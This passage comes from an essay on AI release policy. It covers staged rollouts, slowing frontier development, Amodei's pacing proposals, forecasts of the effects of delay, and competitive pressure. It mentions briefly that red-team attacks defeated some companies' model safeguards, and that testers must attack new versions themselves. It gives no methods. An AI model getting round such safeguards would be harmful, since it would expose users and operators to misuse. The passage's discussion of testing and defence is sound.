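The second, widening the system's permissions, is harder to resist because each new permission looks sensible on its own. An operator could require new evidence before widening any permission. Otherwise, a claim that used to depend on the software could come to depend on the model without anyone deciding that it should.

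### Releasing to a few people first

An operator can take a middle course between holding a release back and shipping it at once, by giving the new version to 5 per cent of users during testing and leaving the rest on the old one. If testing takes 10 days in every 14, the average user has a version with current evidence 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.05 × 10/14). The other 95 per cent of users still wait 10 days for improvements, as they would under a complete hold, but the operator learns how the new version behaves in real use.

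Developers do something similar with their most dangerous models. While Fable 5 was on general sale, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos, the version without the safeguards, only to organisations it trusted.

Staged release works well for finding faults that appear in ordinary use, but it is less good at revealing attacks. If a new version goes to 5 per cent of users first, a criminal outside that group can't attack it, so a fortnight without incidents may reflect who had access more than how secure the system is. If the early users are trusted organisations, hardly any of them will be hostile. Testers therefore have to attack the new version themselves during the first stage. Staged release is also a poor way to deliver an urgent patch, because everybody else stays on the old version with its known weaknesses.

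### Slowing down

Slowing development is an option if testing can't get faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His position is close to the pace argument, but he treats its first premise as something that companies and governments can change.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with proposals for a law, including one that would let the government block the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, through a well-defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. This power could stop a badly defended model from being released, but it would not protect models already in service, which people will continue to use and attack.

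Without waiting for a law, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its parameters, and that no incident prompted the decision. In a comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which might matter more than the delay.

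Others doubt that the delay will achieve much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They cover the training delay and two versions of a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help develop better ones:

| Measure | Status | Median effect in the model |
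|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to training | Under way at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic is trying it as an experiment | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

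The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks that figure slightly underestimates the delay. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the company continues them throughout very rapid progress, and all the estimates are very uncertain.

These figures measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, but an operator would ask what engineers get done during the delay. For security, the success of a six-week delay depends on whether they finish moving the parameters to better-protected servers in that time, not on whether capabilities arrive two days later or much later than that. An outside assessor could check this in January by comparing the state of the servers before and after the delay.

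Lifland's group would go much further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, because it expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mostly about systems that don't exist yet. An operator who wants time to test an email assistant needs days or weeks between changes, and could get them without resolving that disagreement.

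### Why companies don't wait

Any of the four premises could change, because developers choose when to release, how long to test and how many testers to employ. They watch one another when making these choices. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it by delaying a release six weeks.

Testing before release sets a company back less than that comparison suggests. A company that holds every version for 10 days is always 10 days behind where it would otherwise be, but it doesn't fall further behind with each release, as long as the testers keep up. The delay matters most when two companies' products are almost ready at the same time. Opus 4.5 came out a week after Gemini 3 Pro, so a 10-day hold at Google would have put Anthropic first.

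By July 2026, AI companies had weakened some of the safety commitments that were supposed to withstand this kind of pressure. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a public statement in which critics cite that decision. Nine months after dropping the commitments, Anthropic delayed its training run without being obliged to. A customer can take some comfort from the delay, but it shows again that a voluntary policy lasts as long as the company wants it to. If a security claim relies on such a policy, the operator should list changes to the policy, along with changes to the model, as reasons for a reassessment.

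Amodei believes that competition can also push standards up. When new employees say they joined because of a responsible practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also induces others to race by racing to build the most capable models. He considers its safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them justifies the racing. FAR.AI's results partly support both views. Two companies had safeguards that held against every attack, which suggests that high standards can spread, but two competitors were selling models at the same time whose safeguards did not hold.

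A rule that applies to everyone would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting for testers, because competitors would have to wait too. Amodei proposes that the law require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The testers would need enough staff to avoid becoming the bottleneck, and the rule should let urgent security patches through first. An American law also couldn't make Chinese developers wait, and Amodei puts their models at most 6 to 12 months behind.
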